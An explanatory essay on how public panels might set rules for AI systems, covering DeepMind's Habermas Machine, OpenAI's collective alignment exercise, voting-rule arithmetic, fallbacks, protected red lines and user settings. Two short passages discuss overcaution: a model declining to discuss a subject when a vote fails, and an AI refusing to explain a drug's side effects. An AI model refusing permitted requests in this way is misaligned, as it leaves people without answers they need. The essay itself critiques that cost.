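The "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is a Google DeepMind system that helps people write a statement they can all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes how it works. Members of small British groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and showed the group the winning statement. Members then criticised it, and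 the system revised it.

The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views moved closer together. An analysis of the wording found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

The system chose among its drafts by the Schulze method, which uses majority comparisons between pairs of options. A process designed to find common ground can therefore use majority voting, much as the Danish and Swedish parliaments do. But the study compared an AI mediator with human mediators on public policy questions, so we can't conclude from it which voting rule would produce better rules for AI behavior.

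### Public input at OpenAI

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers on sensitive subjects. About a third lived in the United States, and all of them could read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

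An average of 80 percent agreement could include a minority who usually disagreed with the Spec. For example, the average would be about 80 percent if 15 percent of participants agreed with the Spec only 40 percent of the time and everyone else agreed 87 percent of the time.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal review accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most binding rules. The exercise focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among participants for future research. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

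| Trial | Did it compare consensus and majority rules? | Did it measure minority satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, public constitution | No, it compared the public's rules with the developer's | No |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, worst-off group | Partly, it compared the worst-off group's reward with an average | Only for simulated users |
| Tessler and colleagues, AI mediator | No, it compared AI and human mediators | Partly, since participants rated the statements |
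| OpenAI, collective alignment | No | No |
| Anthropic, survey of 81,000 users | No | No |

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could randomly assign panels to majority rule, a two-thirds rule or cross-group consent, give them all the same questions, and train a separate model on each panel's rules. Members of minorities could then rate each model's answers without knowing which panel's rules it was trained on. Until someone does this, much of the evidence for consensus-style AI rules will be indirect.

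### Borrowing evidence from countries

"Consensus" could mean several things in AI rule-setting, and each has a different political counterpart. Anyone who borrows the idea from countries therefore has to decide which institution to copy.

| Feature of AI rule-setting | Closest political institution | Evidence from countries |
|---|---|---|
| A panel that mirrors the population | Proportional elections | Better representation of women, uncertain effect on how well countries are governed |
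| Regular bargaining among developers, users and affected groups | Corporatism | May explain many of Lijphart's results on governing, but depends on the measure |
| A two-thirds vote | Constitutions that only a supermajority can amend | No clear effect as part of Lijphart's federal-unitary score |
| Consent from every group | Consociational vetoes | Reassuring in some peace settlements, with a risk of deadlock |
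| Limits that no vote can override | Constraining power-sharing | Less civil war and fewer democratic breakdowns |

Lijphart's favorable results don't extend to a two-thirds vote. If corporatism explains many of those results, a proportional panel might also bring few of the benefits. AI has no established equivalent of employers and unions who bargain over the same issues every year and have to live with the result.

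The outcomes don't match well either. Disputes over how a chatbot discusses religion are unlikely to cause a civil war, so the nearest counterpart to peace may be that people who dislike a rule keep accepting the process that made it. Good government might correspond to clear rules that prevent harm, that a developer can update quickly, and that models follow. There is no reason to think that institutions associated with low inflation would also produce these outcomes.

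Representation has a closer counterpart, but a developer can achieve it more directly by sampling a panel to match the population. That panel will be about half women whether it decides by majority or unanimity. Minority satisfaction has the closest counterpart, because researchers can ask members of a minority what they think of a model just as they ask them about democracy. But the evidence from countries on this outcome is among the most mixed.

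Many of the causes that might explain the success of consensus democracies are also missing from AI rule-making. AI panels have no party lists to balance, and if a panel meets only once, an outvoted group can't try to split the majority later. Users of an AI system can't threaten to return to war, although they can complain, lobby or leave.

Users can leave an AI company more easily than most citizens can leave a country. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, argues that competition between AI companies gives people choice. Switching can help someone who dislikes a chatbot's answers about their religion, but it doesn't help someone whose neighbor uses that chatbot to write lies about them.

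Laboratory experiments are in some ways a better guide than countries, because the groups in them, like groups writing rules for AI, had no parties or armies. The experiments suggest that requiring unanimity makes members harder to ignore but causes some delay. However, students dividing £20 face a very different decision from people deciding how an AI system should discuss abortion.

### Two rules and three groups

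Suppose a public panel represents three groups that make up 60, 25 and 15 percent of the population. It votes on two versions of a rule for how an AI system discusses religion.

| | Group of 60% | Group of 25% | Group of 15% | Total support | Simple majority | Two thirds | Majority in every group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 80% | 40% | 30% | 62.5% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Rule B | 62% | 58% | 55% | About 60% | Passes | Fails | Passes |

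Overall support for Rule A is 0.60 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.15 × 30 = 48 + 10 + 4.5 = 62.5 percent. For Rule B, it is 37.2 + 14.5 + 8.25 = 59.95 percent. If the panel can adopt only one rule and picks the one with more votes, A wins. But only 36 percent of people in the two smaller groups combined support A, compared with 57 percent for B. B has about 25 fewer supporters per thousand people overall, but most members of every group accept it.

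A two-thirds vote doesn't have the same effect, because it rejects both rules, including the one with broad support. It could also pass a rule with 95 percent support in the largest group and only 25 percent in each of the two smaller groups, because total support would be 67 percent.

Cross-group consent also has practical problems. A panel of 1,000 would include about 150 people from the smallest group, so their 55 percent support for Rule B would have a margin of error of about 8 points. B's majority in that group could be an accident of who was on the panel. Adding groups also makes agreement harder. If a proposal has a 90 percent chance of winning each group, independently of the others, it has a 73 percent chance of winning all three but only a 35 percent chance of winning ten.

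The designers also have to choose the groups. Naming them in advance can leave people out, as Bosnia's constitution does. Using software to find them, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids a fixed list but may miss a small religious minority whose members otherwise vote like their neighbors.

### When the vote fails

Now suppose support for Rule B in the smallest group is 45 percent instead of 55. B still has about 58 percent support overall, but it fails under cross-group consent. The AI system still has to respond somehow to questions about religion, so it will follow another rule or habit, often the developer's existing rule.

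If support for the existing rule is 50, 30 and 20 percent in the three groups, its overall support is 40.5 percent. The veto has then kept a rule that is less popular than B in every group, including the one that blocked B. This can easily happen when people vote "agree" or "disagree" on a proposal by itself, because someone who dislikes both rules may not realise that rejecting the proposal keeps the existing rule. A better ballot would print the existing rule next to the proposal and ask people which they prefer.

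In 2023, Huang and colleagues included neither of the two opposing statements about liberty and the common good in the constitution, which left such trade-offs to the model. In OpenAI's exercise, by contrast, the company could keep its existing text if participants disagreed among themselves.

A developer that benefits from the fallback has little reason to help a divided panel agree. It can also influence the outcome by choosing the questions, as OpenAI did when it selected the prompts. The alternatives have costs too:

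| What happens if there is no agreement | Who is likely to benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's existing rule stays | The developer and people who like the existing rule | Rewards deadlock |
| The model declines to discuss the subject | People who want caution | Fails people who need an answer |
| Each user chooses a setting | Users with unusual preferences | Doesn't protect other people |
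| Majority rule applies after a delay | The largest group | That group can simply wait |
| An independent body decides | Whoever has influence over that body | Weakens the public's role |

A rule with an expiry date might encourage further bargaining. But a replacement has to be ready when the rule expires, and Bosnia had none when its rules for personal identity numbers lapsed.

### Protected limits and group vetoes

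A panel could exempt some rules from voting, which would protect minorities without giving any group a veto. For example, no majority could make an AI system help users harass people because of their religion. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains "red-line principles" of this general kind, which rule out uses such as building biological or nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 update left them unchanged.

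Protected limits have two advantages over group vetoes. They can cover individuals who don't belong to any recognized group, and nobody can use them to block an unrelated rule to extract a favor. Civil-war research also favors such limits over guaranteed places for groups, but it does so because secure rights make rebellion less attractive, which has little to do with chatbots.

Courts can enforce constitutional limits against the government. OpenAI's red lines bind users and outside developers, but OpenAI wrote them and can change them. They would be much closer to constitutional limits if OpenAI needed an outside body's consent to weaken them.

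Vetoes can prevent harms that the people writing the rules overlook. For example, a rule on how an AI system depicts sacred figures might offend believers but seem harmless to everyone else. One compromise is to let a group that names a specific harm suspend a proposal until an independent panel decides whether the objection is justified. Bosnia's vital-interest veto works somewhat like this. How well such a system works depends heavily on who appoints the panel.

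### Settings and expert judgment

Many questions don't need a collective decision. If some people want short answers and others want long ones, each can choose. Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, users and developers could override most of the guidelines within limits that the company set. OpenAI's collective alignment work also raised the possibility of several defaults that reflect different values. In the example above, supporters of Rule A and Rule B could each use their preferred version, as long as the rule affects only the person asking.

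This reply is convincing for tone, length and level of detail, but less so for defaults on sensitive subjects, because many people will never change them, and OpenAI itself calls defaults powerful. It fails where one person's setting harms someone else. For example, a user shouldn't be able to switch off a rule against stalking advice.

Some safety limits raise a different problem because they depend on technical facts. A representative panel has no special ability to tell whether a set of laboratory instructions would help someone make a dangerous virus. OpenAI's participants judged individual answers, while its internal reviewers also considered risks that a single answer wouldn't reveal, such as mass manipulation. A panel could hear from experts first but might not be able to see the most dangerous evidence.

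Experts can estimate how likely a harm is, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept. They may also share the developer's interests if the developer pays them. Independent experts could set a minimum level of protection, and the public could decide whether to go further. A simple majority could then be enough to add a safeguard, while removing one would require broader agreement. That makes sense where wrongly removing a safeguard would do much more damage than wrongly adding one. It might not make sense for medical questions, because an AI system that refuses to explain a drug's side effects can also hurt people.
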